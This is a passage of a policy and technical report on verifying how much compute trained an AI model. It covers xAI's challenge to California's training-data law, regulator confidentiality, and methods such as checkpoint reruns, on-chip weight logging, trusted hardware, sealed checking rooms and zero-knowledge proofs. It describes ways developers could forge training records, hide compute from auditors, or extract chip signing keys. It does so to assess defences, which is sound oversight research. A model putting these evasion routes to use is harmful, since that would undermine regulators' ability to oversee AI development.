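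California may eventually want more openness about compute. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. A compute threshold does poorly on that criterion as long as developers keep their totals secret.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The main US court case on compelled disclosure about AI training concerns data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data sets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the collection dates and any use of synthetic data. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general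 on 29 December 2025 and published a brief summary of its own data the next day.

xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. Its lawyers wrote that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The claim has some support in earlier cases. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data after promising confidentiality. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

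On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013 while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that data sets could be trade secrets, but that xAI had described the industry in general terms without alleging that its own data sets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. A developer claiming an architecture as a trade secret would probably have to identify which features differ from published designs.

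xAI also argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The judge distinguished between laws that make a company inform the public directly and laws that make it report to the government. He put AB 2013 in the first group, which normally faces the strictest constitutional test. But he found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help customers choose between products. That called for a less demanding test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial state interest and go no further than necessary.

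The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, which was not enough to block the law. He also rejected, on the evidence so far, xAI's complaint that the law is too vague. The court did not declare the law constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The duty to publish summaries remains in force, and the lower-court case is on hold. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would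 have to reveal. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

Another November ruling from the same court may be relevant. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California can require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks. A training compute total is more like the emissions data that California can require, because it measures the company's own activity. The analogy is loose, though, and doesn't extend to a description of the architecture.

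A law requiring developers to report compute confidentially to a state would be easier to defend than AB 2013. The takings argument would be weaker because the information would keep its value to the company as long as officials kept it secret. The free-speech argument would probably be weaker too, because the company would be reporting to the government instead of the public.

### Can regulators keep the secret?

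Developers worry about leaks, hackers, and officials who later work for a competitor. Regulators can answer that other industries already give the government information at least as valuable. A company that makes a drug ingredient can describe its manufacturing process in a confidential file at the US Food and Drug Administration. A drug company that buys the ingredient can rely on the file in its own application without seeing it. Hedge fund managers report their funds' borrowing and investments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a form that is not public. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses a trade secret can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

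Regulators in these industries have also had serious breaches. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, and traders used unpublished earnings reports to make more than $4 million. In 2020 hackers stole documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, and some later appeared online. A regulator that held the training recipes of every leading AI company would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, which would not be deterred by criminal penalties for officials.

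How much harm a leak would do depends partly on how long the information stays useful. An unpublished earnings report loses its value once the company announces its results, while a manufacturing process can stay valuable for decades. A layer count may be of little interest after a few model generations, but competitors could use a good training recipe for longer. The risk from leaking a compute total alone seems small enough that confidential filing is probably sufficient.

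Regulators could reduce the danger by reading sensitive records at the developer's offices and taking away only their conclusions. Article 78 of the EU AI Act already has a similar rule for police, immigration and asylum authorities that provide their own high-risk AI systems. Their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only market surveillance staff with the right security clearance may see it. Private developers have no such right under the Act, but Article 78 doesn't prevent the AI Office from agreeing to inspect their records this way.

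Confidentiality also does nothing to make a figure accurate, because officials still have to establish that the records describe the run that took place.

### Where confidentiality law is weakest

Confidentiality rules work best when the developer can take the regulator to court and the regulator has no interest in using the secret. Both conditions are less likely to hold when a foreign company files details of its algorithm with a government that supports domestic competitors. If a competitor obtained the information, the company would have trouble proving where it came from, and local courts might be unwilling to help.

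Private auditors raise a milder version of the problem. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire independent auditors, who could also work for competing companies. A contract can forbid an auditor to disclose one client's architecture, but the auditor will still know it when advising the next client.

Legal protection is weakest between rival states. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, each would want to check the other's compute. Neither could rely on a court to punish the other's inspectors for passing on what they learned, because the inspectors' own government might have ordered them to do it. In 1999, for example, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying.

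The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this partly by physically limiting what inspectors see. During a challenge inspection, the host country can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Such limits are harder to arrange for training compute, because inspectors who use the architecture method need details of the model to calculate the total. The host country would have to show them those details or find a way to prove the total without them.

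## Checking a run by repeating parts of it or by trusted hardware

A training run is a long series of similar steps, so an auditor who doubts the trainer's records can repeat some of the steps and compare the results. To do this, the auditor needs the model's architecture, its weights at the start of those steps and the training data. A trainer who doesn't want to show the auditor these things can have a machine do the checking, such as a chip that signs a record of what it ran, or a group of sealed computers that releases only the type of answer agreed in advance.

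### Rerunning segments between checkpoints

Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a run can resume after a crash. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, used these to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer keeps the checkpoints, the training settings, a list of the data in each step and a hash of that data. The auditor then does the following:

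1. Test whether the first checkpoint looks like the random numbers that training normally starts from.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. Rerun the segments with the largest movements, because honest training usually moves in small steps and a false record is more likely to contain jumps.
4. Accept a segment if the rerun ends within an agreed distance of the trainer's next checkpoint.

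Two runs of the same program on the same data give slightly different weights, so an auditor who repeats part of a training run can't expect to match the original weights exactly. Jia and colleagues measured this difference on two small image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, as a percentage of the distance between two models trained separately from different random starts. The difference was about 0.1% after rerunning a single step. After rerunning the whole of ResNet-20's training it was 96%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. An auditor therefore has to check short segments of the run.

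The test of whether the starting weights are random matters most for checking reported compute, because without it a trainer could hide the first half of a run by presenting half-trained weights as the random start. In the experiments, ResNet-20's weights failed the test after seven training steps on average, and ResNet-50's after one.

Other researchers soon showed that people could forge records that passed the checks. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) attributes this weakness to the fact that honest reruns differ, which forces the auditor to accept results that only roughly match. The scheme also assumed that a forger would want to use less compute than the real training took. But a developer hiding compute from a regulator has already paid for the real run and might pay for a second one to cover it up.

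The auditor in this scheme sees the weights, settings and data for the segments it checks. The share of the training data it sees depends on how many times the model trains on each example. The image classifiers made 200 passes through their data, so an auditor that checked 1% of each pass would see about 87% of the examples. Language models train on most of their text only once or a few times, so checking 1% of a run would expose little more than 1% of the text.

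Checking 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's training would take 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 11 days on 1,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed. If Meta had divided the run into 1,000 segments, storing the weights from every checkpoint would take about 810 terabytes. The running averages that the training software needs to resume would add about twice that much.

### Shavit's proposal to log weights on the chips

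*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea for governments that want to enforce limits on training. Firmware, the software built into a chip, would pause the chip at random moments and hash the part of the model in its memory. The moments would be random because a trainer who could predict them could swap in false weights just before each one. Inspectors would later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the trainer would have to produce a transcript of the run that led to those weights, consisting of the settings, the data in order and the checkpoints.

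The trainer would give the inspectors only a hash of the transcript, then load the transcript itself into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would rerun some segments and report whether the results matched the transcript. It could also check whether the run complied with the rules, for example by adding up its compute. The architecture would stay private as long as the cluster didn't leak it.

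Shavit calculated that about 770 chip inspections a year would enforce a limit of roughly 10^25 FLOP on a fleet of 100,000 chips, if each chip logs its weights once every ten days on average. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month of the end of the run. But that chance applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a chip is unlikely to log its weights just after the run passes the limit. To catch runs that barely exceed 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to set their target at half that figure and examine about twice as many chips. They would also need a register of who owns which chips.

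A trainer could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. The inspectors could then use the seed to generate the same starting weights themselves.

Shavit did not build the system, and left open how to check a transcript with little computation while making the check hard to cheat. The firmware would also need security features that many chips already in use lack.

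### Testing what the model remembers

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) found that a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. The advantage is largest at the next checkpoint and then fades. An auditor can therefore check a training transcript by taking a small sample of the text from each segment and testing whether the advantage appears at the right checkpoint. This only requires running the model forward, so it takes much less compute than repeating the training.

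Choi and colleagues also made the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the data set. The trainer hashes the data together with a random number and uses the result as the seed for both. Changing a single character of the data would produce a completely different order, which makes it much harder to fit a false record to an existing model.

The researchers tested the method on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to 1 billion parameters. The combined checks dealt with all the forgeries published by then. With a 1% sample of the text, the new tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting any segments that are rerun.

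The memory test can show that a trainer claimed more data than it used. A developer trying to stay below a compute threshold would instead train on data it didn't report. The auditor can't test for text it doesn't know about, so it has to rerun segments to detect the hidden training. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24. If it spread the hidden training evenly, every segment would contain a third more training than the developer reported, and rerunning almost any of them would expose the difference. If it put the hidden training into a few segments, the weights would move unusually far there, and the auditor would know which segments to rerun.

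Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could go undetected. That is a serious problem for someone looking for copyrighted books or a hidden backdoor. It matters much less for measuring compute, because a small amount of extra data adds only a small amount of unreported training. The exception is a model very close to the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

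Srivastava and colleagues point out that the brief memory effect may not always occur. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues object in *Verde* (2025) that the method offers no rigorous guarantee, and Choi and colleagues themselves describe it as an initial proposal. The trainer must also give the auditor the data, weights and code, though Choi and colleagues suggest that an isolated cluster could limit this disclosure.

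### Compute that a rerun doesn't reveal

The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run, so the trainer can't specify it in advance. Shavit's idea of committing to the data beforehand has the same limitation.

Even if an auditor could rerun the updates, it would also have to check the compute used to generate the model's answers. The European Commission counts this compute, and it can exceed the compute used for the updates. The same applies to private synthetic data that the developer generated before the run. The auditor could confirm that the model trained on this data without learning how much compute was used to generate it.

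For now, then, rerunning segments is mainly a way to check pre-training. That is still most of the compute for many models.

### Why chips disagree about rounding

Chips keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a calculator that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and if it adds another 0.4, it still gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

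An AI chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip split it differently, so their results differ slightly. These differences grow during training because each step builds on the one before. Jia and colleagues tried the standard software settings for making results repeatable. For ResNet-20, these settings reduced the error of a full rerun from 96% to 57%, but they slowed training and made the model less accurate. For ResNet-50, they didn't reduce the error.

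Srivastava and colleagues solved the problem for small models. Their software calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between chips. A few remain where two chips get results on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

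With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced exactly the same weights. The tests covered full training of a 23-million-parameter ResNet-50 and fine-tuning of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The trainer's log had tens or hundreds of millions of entries per step, and the auditor needed at most about 25 of them.

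Because the weights match exactly, the two sides can compare short hashes instead of measuring distances. The auditor repeats the whole run, and each side builds a Merkle tree from its checkpoints. If the roots differ, the two sides work down the trees to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then reruns only the training that led to that checkpoint, which exposes a false accusation by either side. Computer scientists call such schemes optimistic because everyone accepts the trainer's claim unless somebody challenges it.

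A complete rerun of Llama 3.1 405B would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about three years, so a regulator could hardly do this routinely. It could instead rerun randomly chosen segments with the same rounding method. Srivastava and colleagues didn't test this, but it would remove the tolerance that made early records forgeable. Their method doesn't yet work for training spread across many machines, which every frontier model needs. It also calculates at higher precision than the final model requires, which would be a heavy burden for developers who use 8-bit numbers to save time. The auditor would still need the model's architecture, data and settings.

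Software by Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, makes every chip add numbers in the same order, so no rounding log is necessary. With it, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took about 60% longer on an A100 chip. Two or more companies perform the same training job, and the customer gets the right result if at least one of them is honest. If the results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverged, then the first operation that differs within that step, and recalculates only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

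The trainers also save only a few checkpoints instead of thousands, and if there is a dispute they rerun the relevant part and save more. With 20 checkpoints in each round, a trainer repeats less than 6% of the run. A regulator could borrow this technique, but the scheme as a whole suits customers who rent computing power better than it suits frontier developers. A developer would have to pay another company to repeat its training, and would have to show its architecture and data to that company and its architecture to the referee.

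### Chips that sign a record of what they ran

Trusted hardware lets an auditor check a run without repeating the training, through a process called attestation. The manufacturer gives each security chip a private key, which the chip uses to sign statements, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. As a server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware to the training program. The security chip combines these hashes into a single value and signs it. Changing any of the software would change the value, so an auditor who knows the value for an approved set of software can tell whether the server ran it.

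A signed record identifies the program but does not guarantee that it counts compute correctly, so the auditor has to read the program's code. The model's architecture could still stay private if the program took it as a secret input and released only a signed answer, such as "below 10^25 FLOP".

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a working example from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security. AICert uses a trusted platform module, a security chip found in most servers. The module records the state of the server's software and links the training code and data to the resulting weights in a signed certificate. Anyone who has the data can hash it and check that the hash matches the certificate.

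AICert worked only for fine-tuning, on Microsoft's Azure cloud and with publicly available data. No third party had audited it, and its developers had not tested how well it resisted attacks. It showed that existing hardware can tie a model to a record of its training, but under conditions very different from those of a frontier run, which uses tens of thousands of chips and secret data.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose new hardware for proving claims about how much compute a model used. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. These processors would combine their records across a cluster and sign a claim such as "this model used less than X FLOP", without revealing the exact total or the design. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would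 erase the signing key. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is possible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

There is little evidence on how much protected modes on chips such as the H100 slow down the work. Srivastava and colleagues mention a slowdown but give no figure. Petrie and colleagues report that, as of April 2025, these modes did not support jobs that use several GPUs together, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. A measurement on a single chip would be a poor guide to the slowdown in a large training run, because encrypting the traffic between chips could account for much of it.

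Physical security is a more basic problem, because the trainer must be unable to tamper with machines it owns. Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting the signing key from even one GPU could destroy all the guarantees. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract secret keys from up-to-date machines. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but argues that most such attacks leave physical damage that inspectors could find. Signed records from chips in the trainer's own building are therefore much more convincing if inspectors can examine the chips.

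The auditor must also trust the manufacturer. The European Commission might accept a signature from an Nvidia chip, but China would have good reason not to rely on one in an arms control agreement with the United States.

### A sealed room for checking records

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design that doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Its basic pattern is the same as in the LessWrong proposal described earlier. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya wrote it for rival governments and assumes that each has the best hackers in the world.

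Network taps hash the data centre's traffic and send only the hashes out of the building, through an optical fibre that splits so that the trainer and the auditor receive the same signal. The trainer recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the auditor's taps aren't sending out anything else.

When the auditor picks a hash at random, the trainer loads the matching records into a sealed room inside its data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters with no connection to the outside. The trainer trusts one, the auditor trusts another and a third party supplies the third. All the clusters receive the same records, check them against the hashes and repeat the computation. They release a statement only if their answers match, in a format both sides have agreed on.

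Each cluster can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation even if its owner doesn't trust them. A small, simple computer sends the chips the inputs but not the result that the trainer claimed, then compares that result with the chips' output. Because the chips never receive the claimed result, they can't copy it to fake a match.

A malicious machine could still leak information by causing disagreements, since each failure to answer can carry one bit. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if there are more. The trainer also passes outgoing messages through its own equipment to remove any signal hidden in their timing or in the light that carries them.

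For a rerun to match exactly, the trainer must record details such as the chip type, the software versions and how it divided the work. The checking software can then reproduce the original order of additions on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for text generation with a 4-billion-parameter model, but not for training.

Random checks keep the work small. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. Nobody has built the whole system, but Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He also wants it to use parts that are already on sale, so that governments could install it within weeks or months.

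The biggest gap for a compute audit is that the design works better for running finished models than for training them. When a model answers users, taps can monitor the relatively light traffic in and out of a group of a few hundred chips. During training, the chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data with one another, so the taps would have to sample those much faster links, or the monitored area would have to cover the entire training cluster. Engineers are still investigating whether sampling the faster links is practical.

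Arms control offers some precedent for the sealed room. Researchers have built devices that measure radiation from a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only whether the warhead passed. But those devices perform one narrow calculation, while the sealed room would have to run large AI models and handle weights and training data.

A domestic regulator could probably use a simpler version. The European Commission and a developer can settle disputes in court, and neither is likely to tamper with chips during manufacture. They might accept one isolated cluster under joint supervision, much as Shavit proposed. For a one-off check of pre-training, the developer could load its checkpoints there without installing taps, although the Commission would be less sure that the records were complete.

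### The methods compared

Rerunning segments on the developer's premises is currently the most practical of these methods for checking pre-training, but the inspectors would see the architecture. The methods that could hide the architecture from inspectors all rely on having a machine process it instead, and nobody has demonstrated any of these methods on a frontier run. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if the proofs became efficient enough.

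| Method | Who or what the parties must trust | What the auditor sees | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The auditor | Weights, settings and data for the checked segments | Checkpoint storage and partial reruns | Tested on small image classifiers; forgeable |
| Chip logs with a shared cluster | Chip firmware and the cluster | Hashes and the result | Not measured | Design only |
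| Proof of training data | The auditor | Data, weights and code | About 1.3% of training compute, plus reruns | Tested on models up to 1 billion parameters; excludes reinforcement learning |
| Optimistic verifiable training | The auditor | Architecture, data and settings | A full rerun; training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long | Tested up to 117 million parameters |
| Repetition by a second company | At least one honest company | Architecture, data and starting weights | At least one more full run; about 60% extra time per run | Tested at 1 billion parameters |
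| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer and the chips' physical protection | Potentially only a signed statement | No reliable figure for large runs | Demonstrated for fine-tuning |
| Sealed checking room | Each side's own computers and joint physical security | An agreed statement | Target below 10% of hardware cost | Working draft; taps for training unresolved |

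## Proving a run in zero knowledge

With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer runs the checking program on its own computers and sends the auditor a short proof that the program accepted the training records. The auditor doesn't need the records or a trusted machine to process them. Since 2023, researchers have proved small pieces of training this way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed an audit that would cover a whole pre-training run, but nobody has built it.

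### What existing systems prove

Most zero-knowledge systems for AI prove that a committed model gave a certain answer. Customers can use such a proof to check whether a provider ran the model it advertises. One such system, zkLLM, takes about 13 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, according to the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). A newer one, *Sable* (2026), handles a complete 64-layer model. An auditor can't use these proofs to learn how much compute went into training the model.

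The same is true of *zkLLMPoT*, even though its name stands for a proof of training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the trainer can't tune the model to the texts. But the proof leaves out the backward pass and the weight updates, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 10^26 could have equally valid proofs of the same score.

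*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that lets a trainer prove that a committed model came from a committed data set through gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that make up training. Each new proof also covers the proofs of all earlier steps, so the auditor checks only the latest one. That proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run was. An auditor who knew the number of steps and the number of operations in each could multiply the two to get the training compute.

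The developers tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per training step. Proving each step took 22 minutes, though *zkLLMPoT* gives about 15 minutes for the same system. An earlier system, *zkDL* (2023), was the first to prove deep learning training in zero knowledge, for networks of a similar size.

VeriLoRA, first described in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), works with much larger models because it proves a lighter kind of training, a fine-tuning method that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains only some small added tables. The proof covers the forward pass, backward pass and update for one step, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. When Xia and colleagues ran the system on texts of 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter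 one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, proving took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the training step itself, depending on the length of the text. VeriLoRA's developers had reported a slowdown of about a thousand times. Xia and colleagues' measurements are not fully independent, since Taotao Wang worked on both papers.

| System | What the proof establishes | Largest model tested | Proving time | Use for a compute audit |
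|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A committed model gave this output | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | None |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A committed model gets this score | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, covering the main operations | None |
| Kaizen | A committed model came from these training steps | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step | Could support a full count, but only for tiny models |
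| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step ran correctly | 13 billion parameters | About 4 to 5 minutes per step | Covers that step only |

### Why proofs of training are slow

To prove a computation, software first turns it into a long list of equations, called constraints, which all hold only if every intermediate result is correct. A matrix product becomes many multiplications and additions. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table of correct answers. The prover commits to all the values and then convinces the verifier that they satisfy the constraints.

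The proof has to account for every intermediate result of training, and there are an enormous number of them. Xia and colleagues report that proving one VeriLoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

At Kaizen's speed, proving a training run of 100,000 steps would take about four years, even for a network 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a frontier run with existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

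### Why ordinary proofs don't match what chips do

The constraints use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at twelve. Every sum in this arithmetic is exact, so the numbers can be added in any order. AI chips round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

Earlier systems avoid the mismatch by converting the model to whole numbers, for example by writing 0.437 as 437 thousandths, and proving the converted model's calculations. For a single answer, the difference between the converted model and the original is usually small enough to ignore. In training, small differences build up from step to step, so the proof would apply to weights that the trainer's chips never produced. If an auditor compared those weights with the trainer's real records, an honest trainer would appear to have lied.

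Developers could remove the problem by training in whole numbers from the start. Current chips can multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add up the results exactly, but no frontier developer pre-trains a model entirely this way. Xia and colleagues consider it an open question whether models trained in such formats would be accurate enough.

A more immediate way to reduce the computation needed for proofs is to commit to records of the whole run and prove only a random sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for models with up to 70 billion parameters, proving randomly chosen layers after the provider has committed to its records. It covers only running finished models, and the prototype doesn't hide the values in its proofs, so it is not yet zero-knowledge. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply the same idea to training and write the chips' rounding rules into the proof's constraints.

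### Commitments before training

The design covers dense models during pre-training in a single data centre. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

Before the run, the trainer writes the training specification, which describes one training step in full. It lists the operations in each layer, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the number format, the type of chip, the order in which the chips add numbers, how they divide the work, and the random seed used to shuffle the data. This detail is necessary because a different order of addition would give different weights.

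The trainer then publishes a single fingerprint:

commitment = H( H(specification) ∥ root(starting weights) ∥ root(data) ∥ H(claims) )

H is a hash function, "root" means a Merkle root, and ∥ means the trainer joins the items before hashing them. The specification stays private, while the claims are public limits that the trainer promises to respect, such as a maximum of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Developers write training code in general-purpose tools such as PyTorch, so they would need software to convert that code into a specification. Nobody has written this converter yet. A bug in the converter could make an honest trainer's proof fail, but it wouldn't help a dishonest trainer pass, because the checker tests the records against whatever specification the trainer committed to.

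### Repeatable arithmetic and published roots

When the auditor later asks about a step, the trainer has to repeat it and get exactly the same numbers, so it must train with routines that always add numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested such routines on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100 chips, and training slowed by 1.6% to 8.2%. They don't yet have a fast solution for training that splits individual layers across several chips.

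During each step, a background process on the chips computes a Merkle root for each of six tables of numbers in every layer. Two are the layer's input and output. The other four are the queries, keys and values that attention uses to compare tokens, and the result of attention. For Llama 3.1 405B, this makes 756 roots per step.

The trainer publishes the roots in a chain, where each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one. The trainer can't later insert, remove or reorder steps without changing every fingerprint that follows. The chain also fixes the number of steps the trainer claims to have taken.

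The trainer must keep enough data to answer questions about those steps. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B after each of 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. For older steps, the trainer could save occasional checkpoints and rerun the training from them, if it also recorded the random seeds and the state of the optimiser.

### The network tap

The network tap guards against a trainer that publishes consistent roots for a run that never took place. It hashes the data that chips in different servers exchange, including intermediate results and error signals.

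If a trainer ran 1.2 million steps but published a chain of one million, the tap would have recorded more exchanges than one million steps produce. The auditor could detect this by comparing the two counts, without any proof.

In the stronger version, the auditor owns the tap. In the weaker version, which data centres could adopt sooner, programmable network cards in the trainer's servers do the hashing and sign the results, but an attacker who tampered with the cards' software could falsify the record. Neither version covers traffic between chips inside the same server.

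The tap and the trainer use different hash functions. The tap uses SHA-256 because standard hardware can compute it fast enough to keep up with the data on the cables. The trainer uses Poseidon, which is slow on ordinary hardware but takes about a hundredth as much computation as SHA-256 to check inside a proof.

To compare the two records, the checker has to know which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model. Nvidia's communication software has no stable, published format, and the layout of the data changes with the software's settings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the central open engineering problem. They suggest modifying the software, adding a layer that copies the data into a standard format, or persuading Nvidia to support such a format.

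### The opening proof

So far the commitment is only a statement of intent. To connect it to a real computation, the auditor picks random positions in the committed data set, and the trainer does the following:

1. Collect the training examples at those positions.
2. Run one complete training step on them from the committed starting weights.
3. Prove that the examples belong to the committed data set, that the step followed the private specification, and that the resulting weights are the first link of the published chain.

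The auditor chooses the positions after the trainer publishes its commitment, so the trainer can't prepare a false step in advance. A complete step also uses every kind of operation in the specification, so the proof should fail if the real training code differs from the specification.

The opening proof does not establish where the starting weights came from, so a trainer could begin with weights it had already trained, and the audit would miss the earlier compute. Shavit proposes generating the starting weights from a public seed, which would address this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave a similar addition to future work.

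### Random challenges

After the opening proof, the auditor checks randomly chosen steps. The trainer must not know in advance which steps will be checked, or it could cheat in the others. The auditor, in turn, must not be able to pick steps to suit itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues solve both problems by having the auditor make a commitment too.

Before training, the auditor picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last entry in the trainer's chain, which fixes the record, and only then reveals the number. A public formula turns the number into a list of steps, layers and table entries to check. The trainer reloads the weights for each chosen step, repeats the computation and produces a proof.

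If the trainer can't supply the data for a chosen step, it fails the audit. The auditor doesn't pick another step, because then a trainer could hide awkward records by claiming to have lost them. So that the trainer doesn't have to keep data for the whole run, the two sides can divide the run into stretches, each with its own secret number, and audit each stretch before the trainer deletes its records. The guarantee covers only the steps the auditor samples, so a single false step could easily go undetected.

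### Checking results instead of redoing the work

The trainer produces its proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove that a program ran correctly on hidden inputs. The program here is a checker that anyone can read. The same checker works for every model because it takes the model's details from the private specification.

The trainer's AI chips repeat the training step at full speed outside the proof, because repeating it inside the virtual machine would take far too long. The chips pass their results to the checker as unverified "hints". The checker first tests whether the hints match the published Merkle roots, so the trainer can't invent new values for the proof. It then recalculates a random sample of the results from their inputs.

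Checking a random sample of a matrix product's results takes much less work than checking them all. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, computing the queries of one layer for 2,048 tokens takes about 5.5 × 10^11 multiplications, each followed by an addition. Each pair takes roughly 90 constraints to check, so checking them all would require about 5 × 10^13 constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that 1,024 chips could prove a billion constraints per second, so the full check would take about 14 hours. Checking 4,605 randomly chosen results, the number they recommend, would take about seven seconds. If 1% of the results were wrong, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

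The constraints have to reproduce the chip's arithmetic, including its rounding. A chip stores −12, for example, as −1.5 × 2^3, which has a sign, some digits and an exponent. All three parts can be expressed as whole numbers, so the constraints can encode exactly how the chip multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running sum and rounds the result. Activation functions, which each layer applies to one number at a time, are easier because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, and a table can list the correct answer for each.

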